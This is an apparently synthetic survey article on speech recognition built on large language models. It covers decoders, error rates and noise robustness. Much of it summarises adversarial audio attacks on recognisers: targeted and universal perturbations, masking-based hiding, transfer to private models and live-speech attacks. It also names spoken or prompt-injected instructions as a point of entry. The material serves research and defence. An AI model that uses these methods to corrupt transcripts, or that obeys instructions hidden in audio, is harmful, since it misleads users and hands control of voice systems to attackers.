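# Speech recognition built on large language models: robustness and attacks compared with conventional neural recognisers

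## How conventional speech recognition works and how its errors are measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded or live speech into text. Captions, dictation software, voice assistants and meeting transcripts depend on it. Older systems combined a model of sounds, a pronouncing dictionary and a model of word order, each built separately. Over the past decade, single neural networks that learn the whole conversion from recordings and their transcripts have replaced these systems, as Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*. Developers now increasingly use a large language model, a network that has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. The model either writes the transcript from encoded audio or corrects another recogniser's transcript.

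Knowledge of text can help a recogniser identify a word obscured by noise, such as a passing lorry. It can also make the recogniser output a likely sentence when the speaker said an unlikely one, and it gives attackers a new target. The baseline for comparison is the conventional recogniser, a neural system with no language model pretrained on text in its decoder. Whisper, released by OpenAI in 2022, counts as conventional because its decoder learned from transcribed speech and not from text alone.

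### From waveform to vectors

Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses audio sampled 16,000 times per second, so a two-second recording of "dinner is at eight" consists of 32,000 numbers. The software slides a 25-millisecond window along them in 10-millisecond steps, measuring the energy at each step in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other, here about 200 frames long. Some other recognisers learn their own features from the raw waveform instead.

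A speech encoder then turns the frames into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Whisper's first layers halve the length of the sequence, leaving one vector for every 20 milliseconds, or about 100 for the phrase. Its later layers compare all positions with one another, so the vector for the vowel in "eight" also carries information about the sounds around it.

There are now 100 vectors for only four words, which is normal because the average word in English conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*. The training transcripts give the words but not when each one occurs. The decoder has to work out which stretch of sound belongs to which letters, and conventional recognisers do this in three main ways.

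### CTC, the transducer and the encoder-decoder

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives every vector a label of its own, either a letter or a special blank. It then merges consecutive repeats and deletes the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin show with the word "dinner" why the blank is necessary. Merging repeats alone would turn a run of n's into a single n and produce "diner". With a blank (written –) between the two n's, the labels d i – n n – n e r r collapse correctly. Many other label sequences collapse to the same word, so the model adds up the probabilities of all of them:

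P(Y | X) = Σ over A of Π over t of p(aₜ | X)

X is the audio, Y the text, A any label sequence that collapses to Y, and aₜ the label at time t. The product contains a strong assumption: given the audio, the label at one moment does not depend on the labels at any other. CTC can therefore compute all its labels at once, which makes it fast. But the output side has no knowledge of spelling or grammar. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, calls this the most criticised feature of the method. He adds that an encoder that compares distant frames can pick up some regularities of language anyway, so "no language model" is a slight simplification. Developers often add a separate language model at the decoding stage and give its score a weight α:

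score(Y) = log P(Y | X) + α log P_LM(Y)

The transducer adds that missing memory through a prediction network, introduced in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012). Similarly to a language model, this network models each output symbol from the symbols before it. A joint network combines the prediction network's state with the current audio vector and emits either a letter or a blank. The system stays at the same point in the audio after a letter, so it can emit another, and moves one step forward after a blank. Each decision needs only the audio received so far and the text already produced, which suits live captions and voice commands. When Li surveyed the field in 2021, the transducer was the most popular end-to-end design in industry.

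In an attention encoder-decoder, the decoder writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a weighted view of the whole encoded utterance:

P(Y | X) = Π over u of P(yᵤ | X, y₁ … yᵤ₋₁)

Here yᵤ is the token at position u. The formula does not require the decoder to move through the audio from left to right or to use all of it. The decoder stops when it produces an end marker. If it fails to stop, it can continue producing tokens until it reaches an external limit, whereas CTC cannot output more letters than the number of vectors the encoder supplies.

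Whisper is an encoder-decoder model trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Radford and colleagues describe its decoder as an "audio-conditional language model". For part of the training, they also gave the decoder the transcript of the preceding passage, hoping it would use this context to resolve ambiguous audio. Early versions tended to write plausible speaker names that were almost always wrong. The decoder had learned to do this because many web transcripts name the speaker, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who it is. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without speaker names stopped this. These invented names are an early, well-documented case of hallucination, which is fluent output that the audio does not support.

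### The language prior

The words "eight" and "ate" sound the same, so to write "dinner is at eight", a recogniser has to assign that sentence a higher probability than "dinner is at ate". The language prior is the probability a model assigns to a word sequence before it takes the audio into account. Older systems computed this prior separately. Given audio X, they chose the text Y that maximised P(X | Y) × P(Y), with the acoustic model supplying the first factor and the language model the second (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*). A modern encoder-decoder fuses the two, so nobody can simply read off the prior or reduce its influence.

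*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts recognisers by where this prior comes from. A plain CTC system has no language model. Whisper has an implicit one, learned from the transcripts of its training audio, and a transducer's prediction network belongs in the same category. The newest systems pass encoded audio to a large language model that learned its prior from text before it received any audio. Written text is far easier to collect than text paired with speech, so the large language model can learn from much more of it.

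Comparisons across these levels need care. Ginjala and colleagues tested a CTC system, wav2vec 2.0, that was trained to transcribe on 960 hours of audiobooks. It misrecognised 1.8% of words on audiobooks and 32% on prompted sentences recorded on mobile phones by speakers of US English. Whisper-large-v3's error rates were 1.9% and 7.8%. The lack of a language model in wav2vec 2.0 may explain some of the gap on the phone recordings, but so may its far narrower training data, and the two figures alone are not enough to separate the causes.

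### Counting errors

Word error rate (WER) compares the recogniser's output with a correct reference transcript. A program finds the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N words in the reference:

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says ten words and the recogniser gets one wrong and adds thirty that nobody said, the WER is 100 × (1 + 0 + 30) / 10 = 310%. An empty transcript scores 100% because every word counts as a deletion. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of words spoken, so a WER above 100% must include insertions. Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, which suits Mandarin and other languages that do not put spaces between words. Jurafsky and Martin list error rates of 1.4% for clear audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner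 parties recorded with distant microphones.

Word error rate (WER) has known weaknesses. It counts an error in "a" the same as an error in "Tuesday". It also counts differences of style, such as "I'm" for "I am", as errors, so evaluators standardise both transcripts before scoring. Radford and colleagues found that this step reduced WER by as much as half on some datasets, so figures from two laboratories may not be comparable unless both used the same rules.

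The three kinds of error point to different causes. A substitution often means that the recogniser confused similar sounds. Deletions suggest speech that was too faint, masked or missing, or a decoder that stopped early. Insertions, especially long runs of them, suggest a decoder that is producing text without support from the audio. Ginjala and colleagues used this breakdown on 511 recordings of Indian-accented English. Whisper-medium had a WER of 13.2%, and the larger Whisper-large-v3 had 19.0%. The increase came from insertions, which rose from 1.5% to 9.6%, while substitutions fell from 10.0% to 8.3%. The higher WER is therefore weak evidence that the larger model had more trouble with the accent. Loops in which its decoder repeated itself produced 43% of the inserted words.

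These are only clues. In one of the same recordings, the speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" and Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". This counts as four substitutions and two insertions. Substitutions usually signal misheard sounds, but here they include most of an invented ending, because the invention was about as long as the phrase it replaced. Only someone who reads the transcript would notice that the ending was invented.

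### Noise and attacks

Audio can go wrong by accident or by design. Random degradation is any damage that takes no account of the recogniser, such as traffic noise, room echo, dropped packets or a stretch of silence. Noise and echo blur the speech but leave it in place, while a gap removes it and leaves the decoder to carry on from whatever else it knows. The usual measure of added noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

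SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the speech / power of the noise)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means fainter noise relative to the speech. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, at 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 40 dB it has 10,000 times the power.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the audio that someone has computed in order to cause an error. In an untargeted attack the aim is any wrong transcript, the more wrong the better. The attacker looks for the small change δ that makes the correct text y as improbable as possible for the recogniser f:

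maximise Loss(f(x + δ), y), while the size of δ stays below a limit

A targeted attack tries to make a sentence of the attacker's choice as probable as possible. This is much harder than an untargeted attack, which can succeed by producing gibberish. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports two word error rates (WERs), one measured against what the speaker said and the other against what the attacker wanted. Under the paper's strongest attack, a CTC recogniser scored 102% on the first and 5% on the second, meaning it transcribed the attacker's sentence almost perfectly instead of the speaker's.

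Most perturbations work on only one recording. A universal perturbation is a fixed sound that works on many recordings, including ones the attacker has never heard. Some attacks alter a digital file, while others must still work after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone across a room.

An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each tiny change to the waveform affects the output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and can at best submit audio and look at the result. They can instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that it transfers to the target.

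How well an attack transfers depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. When Żelasko and colleagues swapped targeted recordings between a CTC recogniser and an encoder-decoder, neither model transcribed the attacker's sentence. Untargeted attacks, at least, can transfer well between related models. Many organisations train a public model such as Whisper further on their own data and keep the result private, but this secrecy gives little protection when the original is public. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed faint untargeted noise on the public originals and never queried the private versions. The noise raised the private models' average WER across Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from 16.4% to 92.6%.

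### Why tolerance of noise does not carry over

Whisper is robust to ordinary noise. In Radford and colleagues' tests with pub chatter in the background, it outperformed all 14 comparison models once the SNR fell below 10 dB. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it is also robust to white-box attacks. The largest Whisper model had a WER of 1.6% on clean audiobook speech and 32.6% under random white noise at an SNR of 0 dB. Optimised noise at 40 dB produced a similar WER, 34.1%, with one ten-thousandth of the noise power.

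They also compared Whisper with a recogniser trained only on audiobooks. Under white noise, that recogniser had an error rate of 89.1%, against 52.0% for a Whisper model of broadly similar size. Under optimised noise at 40 dB, the error rates were 63.2% and 61.5%. Whisper's large and varied training set had made it much more tolerant of random noise but barely more tolerant of optimised noise.

Geometry helps explain why random noise must be much larger than an attacker's perturbation to change a recogniser's answer. A recording can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per reading of the waveform, where crossing a nearby boundary changes the answer. An attacker moves the point straight towards the boundary, whereas random noise moves it in an arbitrary direction, so in d dimensions only about 1/√d of the noise's movement is towards the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and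 Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times larger than the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. An attacker who can alter only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum.

One second of audio at Whisper's sampling rate has 16,000 dimensions, so the factor is about 126, or 42 dB. For five seconds it is 49 dB. Olivier and Raj's two noise levels differ by a similar amount, 40 dB. The similarity is only suggestive, because the theorem concerns systems that choose a single label, and a recogniser makes a long chain of dependent choices. However, it remains true for recognisers that random noise tests only typical directions, so a model can pass such a test even if a decision boundary is very close in another direction.

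Tolerance of noise and tolerance of attacks are somewhat related. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four recognisers with and without added noise, echo and changes of speed, then ran a targeted white-box attack on each. For one encoder-decoder, the augmented training cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 74%, and the successful attacks needed louder perturbations. For another, the rate fell only from 98% to 96%. With either kind of training, the attack always succeeded against a transformer model and a CTC system built on wav2vec 2.0, even though the CTC system had by far the lowest error rate of the four in ordinary noise, at about 5%.

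## Three ways of adding a large language model

Developers can use a large language model to score a recogniser's candidate transcripts, rewrite a finished transcript, or replace the recogniser's decoder. A scoring model never receives the audio and can only choose among the recogniser's candidates. A correcting model usually has no audio either, but it can write anything. A model that replaces the decoder receives the audio in encoded form and writes the whole transcript.

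### Scoring candidates

A recogniser normally keeps several possible transcripts in play. As it decodes, it extends the most probable beginnings by one token at a time and drops the weakest, a procedure called beam search. In shallow fusion, the language model scores the extensions during this search. In rescoring, the recogniser first completes a list of candidates, and the language model then scores each one as a whole. Both methods use the weighted sum already given for CTC, here with λ as the weight:

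score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ log p_LM(y)

The first term comes from the recogniser and the second from the language model. The candidate with the highest score becomes the transcript.

Suppose a speaker says "dinner is at eight" and the recogniser slightly favours "ate", with a log probability of −2.0 against −2.3 for "eight". The language model gives the sentence a log probability of −19 with "ate" and −12 with "eight". With λ = 0 the language model has no effect, and the system writes "ate". With λ = 0.1 the totals are −3.9 for "ate" and −3.5 for "eight", so the system writes "eight".

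Now suppose another speaker says "dinner is at Nate's". The recogniser scores this sentence −1.0 and "dinner is at eight" −3.1, while the language model again scores them −19 and −12. With λ = 0.1 the totals are −2.9 and −4.3, so the system correctly writes "Nate's". With λ = 0.5 the totals are −10.5 and −9.1, so it writes "eight", although the audio clearly favoured "Nate's".

In general, the language model overturns the recogniser's choice a in favour of a likelier sentence b when

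λ > [log p(a | x) − log p(b | x)] / [log p_LM(b) − log p_LM(a)]

Noise tends to bring the recogniser's probabilities for rival candidates closer together. That shrinks the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, so with a λ tuned on clean speech, the language model determines the choice more often in a noisy room. A large λ also favours short transcripts, because every extra word lowers p_LM(y). Developers often add a small bonus per word to compensate.

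If the recogniser already has a prior, as Whisper does, adding a language model counts the prior twice. One remedy is to subtract the score of a language model for text like the recogniser's training transcripts and add the score of one for text like the new material. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) built such a pair of models, one for Japanese talks on everyday topics and one for academic presentations. The recogniser to be adapted already had a large language model as its decoder, so the approaches can be combined.

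Scoring limits the language model's influence on the transcript. In rescoring, it cannot supply a word that appears in none of the candidates. In shallow fusion, it can recover an unlikely word, but only if the recogniser gave that word some probability and the search kept it. The developer can also restore the original recogniser by setting λ to zero, which makes it easy to check whether the language model caused a particular error.

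### Correcting finished text

In generative error correction, a language model receives the recogniser's transcript, or several candidate transcripts, and a prompt to write a corrected version. This works with any recogniser, including a commercial service whose internals are secret, because only text passes between the two systems.

A corrector that receives only text can miss errors that read fluently. When Whisper turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", the result was fluent English, and nothing in it would indicate an error to a corrector without the recording. Some systems avoid this problem by supplying the audio as well. *Speech Encoder Fusion for LLM-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports better results in Dutch from a model that received both speech and first transcripts than from one that received only text.

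### Making the language model the decoder

An LLM-based recogniser has three main parts: a speech encoder, a connector and the language model. Saon, Dekel and colleagues describe a well-documented example, IBM's Granite-Speech, in *Granite-speech* (2025). Its encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, much as a conventional recogniser's does. The encoder is also a complete CTC recogniser that can output characters on its own.

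The connector then adapts the vectors to the language model. It must shorten the sequence, unless the encoder already has, and change each vector's width. *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026), for example, joins an encoder whose vectors have 1,024 numbers to TinyLlama, a small language model whose input vectors have 2,048.

Meanwhile, the software converts a text prompt into vectors, one for each token. In Granite-Speech the prompt might be "Listen to the speech and write down its content", followed by a placeholder. The software swaps the placeholder for the audio vectors and passes the whole sequence to the language model, which outputs the transcript one token at a time. The target is the most probable text given the audio and the prompt:

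y* = argmax over y of P(y | Enc(x), prompt)

P(y | Enc(x), prompt) = Π over t of P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, Enc(x), prompt)

Enc(x) stands for the audio vectors after the connector. No system can compare every possible text, so the search is approximate. Saon and colleagues kept four candidates at a time and penalised tokens that had already appeared in the output, which discourages loops.

Apart from the prompt, the product is the same as Whisper's, and the underlying network is similar. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two groups by whether the decoder was pretrained on text. It lists Meta's "Omnilingual ASR LLM" as having an ordinary transformer decoder, so a product's name does not always show which group it belongs to.

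In the design just described, audio vectors and prompt vectors form one sequence and pass through the same layers, whereas Whisper's decoder attends to the encoded audio through separate attention layers. This difference matters for attacks because nothing in the architecture marks the prompt as a command and the audio as data, so the model has to learn that distinction in training. Like Whisper, this design has no λ that can be lowered.

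Saon and colleagues measured the word error rate of one CTC encoder alone and again after connecting it to an eight-billion-parameter language model. The rate fell on all nine test sets, including from 14.5% to 9.5% on sentences recorded by volunteers and from 4.6% to 2.1% on corporate earnings calls. The smallest relative gain, from 31.0% to 27.6%, came on meetings recorded with distant microphones. The second system also had a trained connector and further training on speech, so not all of the improvement comes from knowledge of text. But the pattern is what one would expect if a language model repairs spelling and word choice more easily than it recovers sounds that the encoder missed.

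### How connectors shorten the audio

Whisper's encoder produces 50 vectors per second of audio, many times the number of words anyone speaks in that time. An hour of speech would fill 180,000 positions in the language model's input, and the computation needed to compare positions grows faster than their number. Developers therefore compress the audio, though at different points in the system.

Qwen2-Audio, a general audio-language model from Alibaba, uses a Whisper-style encoder and averages its output vectors in pairs (pooling with a stride of two), which leaves one vector for every 40 milliseconds of audio.

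Granite-Speech compresses more heavily with a Q-former, a small attention network. The Q-former takes the encoder's vectors in blocks of 15, which cover 0.3 seconds. It uses three trained query vectors to compute three different weighted summaries of each block, then passes them to the language model. Because the weights depend on the content, a Q-former, unlike plain averaging, can give more weight to a consonant than to the pause beside it.

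According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the encoder in Qwen3-ASR shortens the audio itself, from 100 spectrogram frames a second to 12.5 vectors, and a projector then fits these vectors to the language model. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen is similar. It pairs a FastConformer encoder with the language model Qwen3-1.7B, as *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026) describes, and its projector changes the width of the vectors but not their number. FastConformer encoders also shorten the audio eightfold.

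| System | Where the shortening happens | Vectors per second | Vectors for a two-second phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Encoder, then pooling in pairs | 25 | 50 |
| Qwen3-ASR | Encoder | 12.5 | 25 |
| Canary-Qwen | Encoder | 12.5 | 25 |
| Granite-Speech | Pairing of input frames, then Q-former | 10 | 21 |

The last figure is 21 and not 20 because the Q-former pads the final block to its full length.

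The type of connector seems to have only a small effect on accuracy. Saon and colleagues compared the Q-former with a plain two-layer network at the same fivefold compression. On the volunteers' recordings, the Q-former had a WER of 9.6% and the plain network 10.4%, but on most of the other test sets the two differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The plain network did better on one set of meetings recorded with close microphones, at 10.0% against the Q-former's 10.4%. A third connector, which built its output from the language model's own word vectors, did worse than the Q-former on all nine test sets, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points.

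Compression also limits how finely a model can place words in time. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that also works at 12.5 vectors per second and writes timestamps into its transcripts. Its developers first trained it on timestamps with millisecond precision. When they rounded these to multiples of 80 milliseconds, the interval between vectors, the model learned faster and made fewer errors about who spoke when.

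### Which parts developers train

Saon and colleagues trained Granite-Speech's encoder first and then kept its parameters fixed. They then trained the connector together with a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) of the language model. LoRA leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. When the prompt contains no audio, the software switches these matrices off, so the original text model runs with its safety training intact.

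*Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) and its successor describe almost the opposite approach. Alibaba's team first froze the encoder and trained the connector and the whole language model on about 20 million hours of data. They later froze the language model, added LoRA and updated the encoder. For the successor, they finished with reinforcement learning, which rewarded low WER and penalised hallucinated passages in proportion to their length, and with distillation from several specialised models.

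These choices affect security as well as accuracy. Srivastav and colleagues found 78 encoder-decoder combinations among the open models they catalogued. Of these, 25 used a Whisper-type encoder, and four of those 25 had a large language model as the decoder. Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, for instance, has an encoder based on Whisper-large-v3. An attacker can start from a public encoder to build a surrogate for such a system, much as *TransferBreaker* started from public versions of Whisper. Experiments are needed to determine whether the attack still works with the new connector and decoder.

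### Dedicated recognisers and general models

A recogniser built on a large language model can be restricted to transcription. Qwen3-ASR was developed from a general model, Qwen3-Omni, but its developers then trained it to ignore natural-language instructions in the prompt. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* gives protection against injected instructions as one reason. Users can still supply background text, such as names likely to come up. For recordings without speech, the model's fixed output is no language and an empty transcript.

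The prompt determines which task a large audio-language model performs. Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, released in October 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), can turn the same meeting recording into a transcript with speaker labels, an English translation or an answer to a question about what the participants decided, as the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026) explains. Google's Gemini models are more general. Google did not train Gemini 3 Pro specifically for transcription, but its WER on speech directed at voice assistants was 1.7%, compared with 1.6% for the dedicated transcription model Scribe v2, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis updated speech to text benchmark*.

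Many products fall between these extremes. The Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR family accepts instructions about the target language, along with earlier turns of the conversation and lists of expected terms. Its developers included misleading histories in the training data, and the prompt includes a warning that the history may be wrong and an instruction to give priority to the current audio. It can also "polish" a transcript by removing fillers and carrying out a speaker's corrections. Polishing deliberately changes the spoken wording, so a high WER against a verbatim reference does not necessarily mean that the model misrecognised the speech.

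### Which systems lead

Commercial systems have the lowest error rates on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which combines parliamentary speeches, earnings calls and speech directed at voice agents. Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview leads with 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 with 1.9%. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 and China Telecom's Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview both have 2.0%. The general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro has 2.8% at its higher reasoning setting.

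Small gaps in this ranking mean little, because the way a company runs a model can matter more than the choice between two leading models. Whisper-large-v3, for example, scores 4.1% on one hosting service and 10.1% on another. StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR entered at the top in September 2026 with 1.7% (24/7 Wall St., *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*, 2026) and now stands at 2.5%.

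The commercial results also provide little evidence about the value of a language model, because vendors often keep their designs secret. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports accuracy, speed and price but does not describe the architecture.

Open models allow a better comparison. In November 2025, systems that joined a Conformer encoder to a large language model led in English accuracy, according to Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard*. By March 2026, a model without one had overtaken them. Srivastav and colleagues reported these averages over English test sets, with speed as seconds of audio transcribed per second of computing:

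| Model | Decoder | WER | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Transformer, no LLM | 5.42% | 525 |
| Granite Speech 4.0 1B | LLM | 5.52% | 280 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | LLM | 5.63% | 418 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM | 5.76% | 148 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer type | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Transformer, no LLM | 7.44% | 146 |

High accuracy on these recordings evidently does not require a pretrained language model. On English recordings longer than 30 seconds, Canary-Qwen's WER of 11.2% was no better than Whisper-large-v3's, and its speed fell to 16.

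Cohere released a successor, Transcribe 2, on 7 December 2026. Its word error rate of 4.39% is the lowest of any open model and the third lowest overall, as Faisal reports in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard now gives the original Cohere model 6.26% instead of 5.42%, so the new figure is not directly comparable with the March results.

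The ranking changes again in other languages. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR had an average error rate of 15.1% on seven Asian languages in the benchmark GigaSpeechBench, against 26.5% for Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2. On nine languages in FLEURS, another benchmark, MAI-Transcribe-2 did better, with 3.25% against 3.85%. For Mandarin read aloud, the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* lists a published CER of 0.64% for FireRedASR2-LLM and 1.08% for Alibaba's own model. It also describes VibeVoice-ASR, which produces words, speaker labels and timestamps together instead of using separate programs.

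### Where an attacker can reach the system

Any recogniser can be attacked with altered audio. An attacker can design the audio to change the final transcript or the encoder's output vectors, and to change the vectors they need to know only the encoder. A conventional recogniser passes the changed vectors to a decoder that can do little except transcribe or, in Whisper's case, translate, whereas an LLM-based recogniser passes them to a model that may be able to perform many other tasks.

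The text prompt is a second input alongside the audio. Its contents may come from people other than the user, for example when an application adds earlier turns of a conversation or names from a document. Speech can also contain an instruction, which a general model might follow instead of transcribing it. A corrector receives the same words as text, after recognition.

| Point of entry | What an attacker could influence | Does a conventional recogniser have it? |
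|---|---|---|
| Audio | The waveform, as a file or through a loudspeaker | Yes |
| Encoder output | The vectors, usually by altering the audio | Yes, but they feed a decoder with few other tasks |
| Text prompt | Instructions, earlier transcripts, lists of expected terms | Usually not; Whisper accepts preceding text |
| Spoken content | Sentences that the model might obey | No, it has no general ability to follow instructions |
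| Text passed to a corrector | Errors or instructions in the first transcript | Only if a developer adds a corrector |

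## Attacks on conventional neural recognisers

Most known audio attacks were developed against conventional recognisers. Their results are the baseline for judging whether a language model makes a recogniser easier or harder to attack.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker with a recogniser's parameters could make it transcribe a recording as a sentence the attacker chose. The target was DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser that assigns probabilities to the possible characters 50 times a second.

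Ideally, the attacker wants the quietest change δ to a recording x that makes the transcript exactly equal to the chosen sentence t. But a transcript either matches or it doesn't, so a failed attempt gives no clue about how to improve. Carlini and Wagner replaced the exact match with a quantity that changes smoothly:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × Loss(x + δ, t), while the peak of δ stays below a limit τ

The loss is −log P(t | x + δ), which developers also minimise when they train a CTC recogniser. It falls as the chosen sentence t becomes more probable. The term ‖δ‖² is the energy of the change δ, so it penalises loud changes, and c sets the balance between this penalty and the loss.

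The attacker lowers this total in many small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each reading of the waveform, and shifts all the readings slightly in the direction that reduces the total. Training works the same way but adjusts the model's parameters instead of the recording. Once the recogniser outputs the chosen sentence, the attacker tightens the limit τ and continues until no quieter solution appears. A single large step did not work for chosen sentences, because the loss fell and then levelled off.

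Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and tried ten wrong sentences on each. The attack succeeded every time, and they counted only exact matches. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 dB below the peak of the speech, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. (This measure compares peaks, so it is not interchangeable with the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power.)

The ordinary loss unnecessarily keeps raising the probability of letters that are already correct. A loss that ignored those letters made the change to the audio even quieter, at −38 dB on average. However, this quieter version was guaranteed to work only if the decoder took the most likely label at each moment. With beam search, the transcript often came close to the chosen sentence without matching it.

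Removing words was easier than adding them. A perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech could make DeepSpeech output nothing, whereas turning classical music into a chosen sentence took a perturbation only about 20 dB below the music. Long recordings were easier to alter than short ones, partly because the attacker can silence the sounds that do not fit and reuse the rest.

Adding a little random noise to the altered recordings broke the attack, and so did playing them through a loudspeaker. Making the attack withstand added noise required an alteration about 10 dB louder, and withstanding MP3 compression required one about 15 dB louder. Carlini and Wagner left open whether such attacks could work across a room, on any recording or on a different model.

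### Hiding the change from listeners

A perturbation's level in decibels is a poor guide to whether people will notice it, because a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) calculated the masking threshold at each moment and frequency and shaped the perturbation to stay below it. They attacked Kaldi, an older type of system in which a neural network scores the sounds and a separate search finds the words. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases. Listeners who transcribed the altered recordings wrote down the original words and could not make out the hidden ones.

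The most reliable versions exceeded the calculated threshold. The word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence, was 1.8% with no threshold, 7.5% when the perturbation could exceed the threshold by up to 30 dB, 77% when it could exceed it by up to 10 dB, and 129% when it could not exceed it. Music hid the changes better than speech.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, brought the idea to Lingvo, an attention encoder-decoder. They minimised

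Loss(x + δ, t) + α × (average excess of δ over the masking threshold)

It was difficult to produce the sentence and keep the perturbation below the threshold from the start, so the attack first found a small perturbation that produced the sentence, then pushed it below the threshold. The attack still succeeded every time, and a listening study supported the claim that the perturbation was effectively imperceptible.

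For a second version, meant to survive playback in a room, they minimised the average loss over many simulated rooms with different dimensions and echoes. When Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) recreated both attacks in *WaveGuard*, the quiet version succeeded on all 100 recordings and the room version on 47%. They also describe a later attack, *Devil's Whisper*, that hid commands in music and played them to commercial voice assistants. It succeeded with 98% of its target commands, but the result depended on the volume, the distance and the brand of loudspeaker.

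### Attacking speech as it is spoken

An attacker who must compute a perturbation for each finished recording cannot disrupt a live conversation. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker prepares it in advance. Neekhara and colleagues built an early one in 2019 by adjusting a single sound across a set of recordings until it spoiled most of the transcripts.

Hussain and colleagues later recreated the attack against DeepSpeech, using a perturbation that peaked at about 1% of the maximum amplitude. DeepSpeech transcribed one recording as "why didn't o call you back" without the perturbation and as "there ae little ied ne callyuack" with it. The attack changed more than half the characters in 81% of the recordings. But these were the same 100 recordings used to compute the perturbation, so the figure does not measure how well the attack works on new speech.

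Olivier and Raj tested their attack on Whisper's language detection on new recordings. They used 70 sentences in seven languages to compute a single sound meant to make Whisper mistake any speech for Serbian. At a signal-to-noise ratio of almost 40 dB, the sound raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language tested. Other sounds that work across recordings can make Whisper output nothing or switch its task.

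A universal perturbation is the same whatever the speaker says. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to tailor the noise to live speech with an attack they call Semantic Gambit. The attacker transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and a language model (Llama 3 8B) predicts the next few words. A small network then uses the audio, transcript and prediction to generate three seconds of noise, which the attacker adds to the speech that follows. The target recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, has no language model.

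The headline result is a WER of 35.6%, up from about 2%, at an SNR of 20 dB. An otherwise identical attack without the text reached 15.2%, and a reimplementation of the best earlier live attack reached 12.2%. However, these figures assume that the noise is ready the instant the attacker stops listening. In practice the computation took 0.56 to 0.73 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the language model's prediction. Averaging the published WERs over the four listening times gives a more sober picture:

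| Delay before the noise starts | Universal sound | Audio only | Audio, transcript and prediction | Audio, transcript and the actual next words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.5 seconds | 13.9% | 17.1% | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| 1 second | 12.2% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

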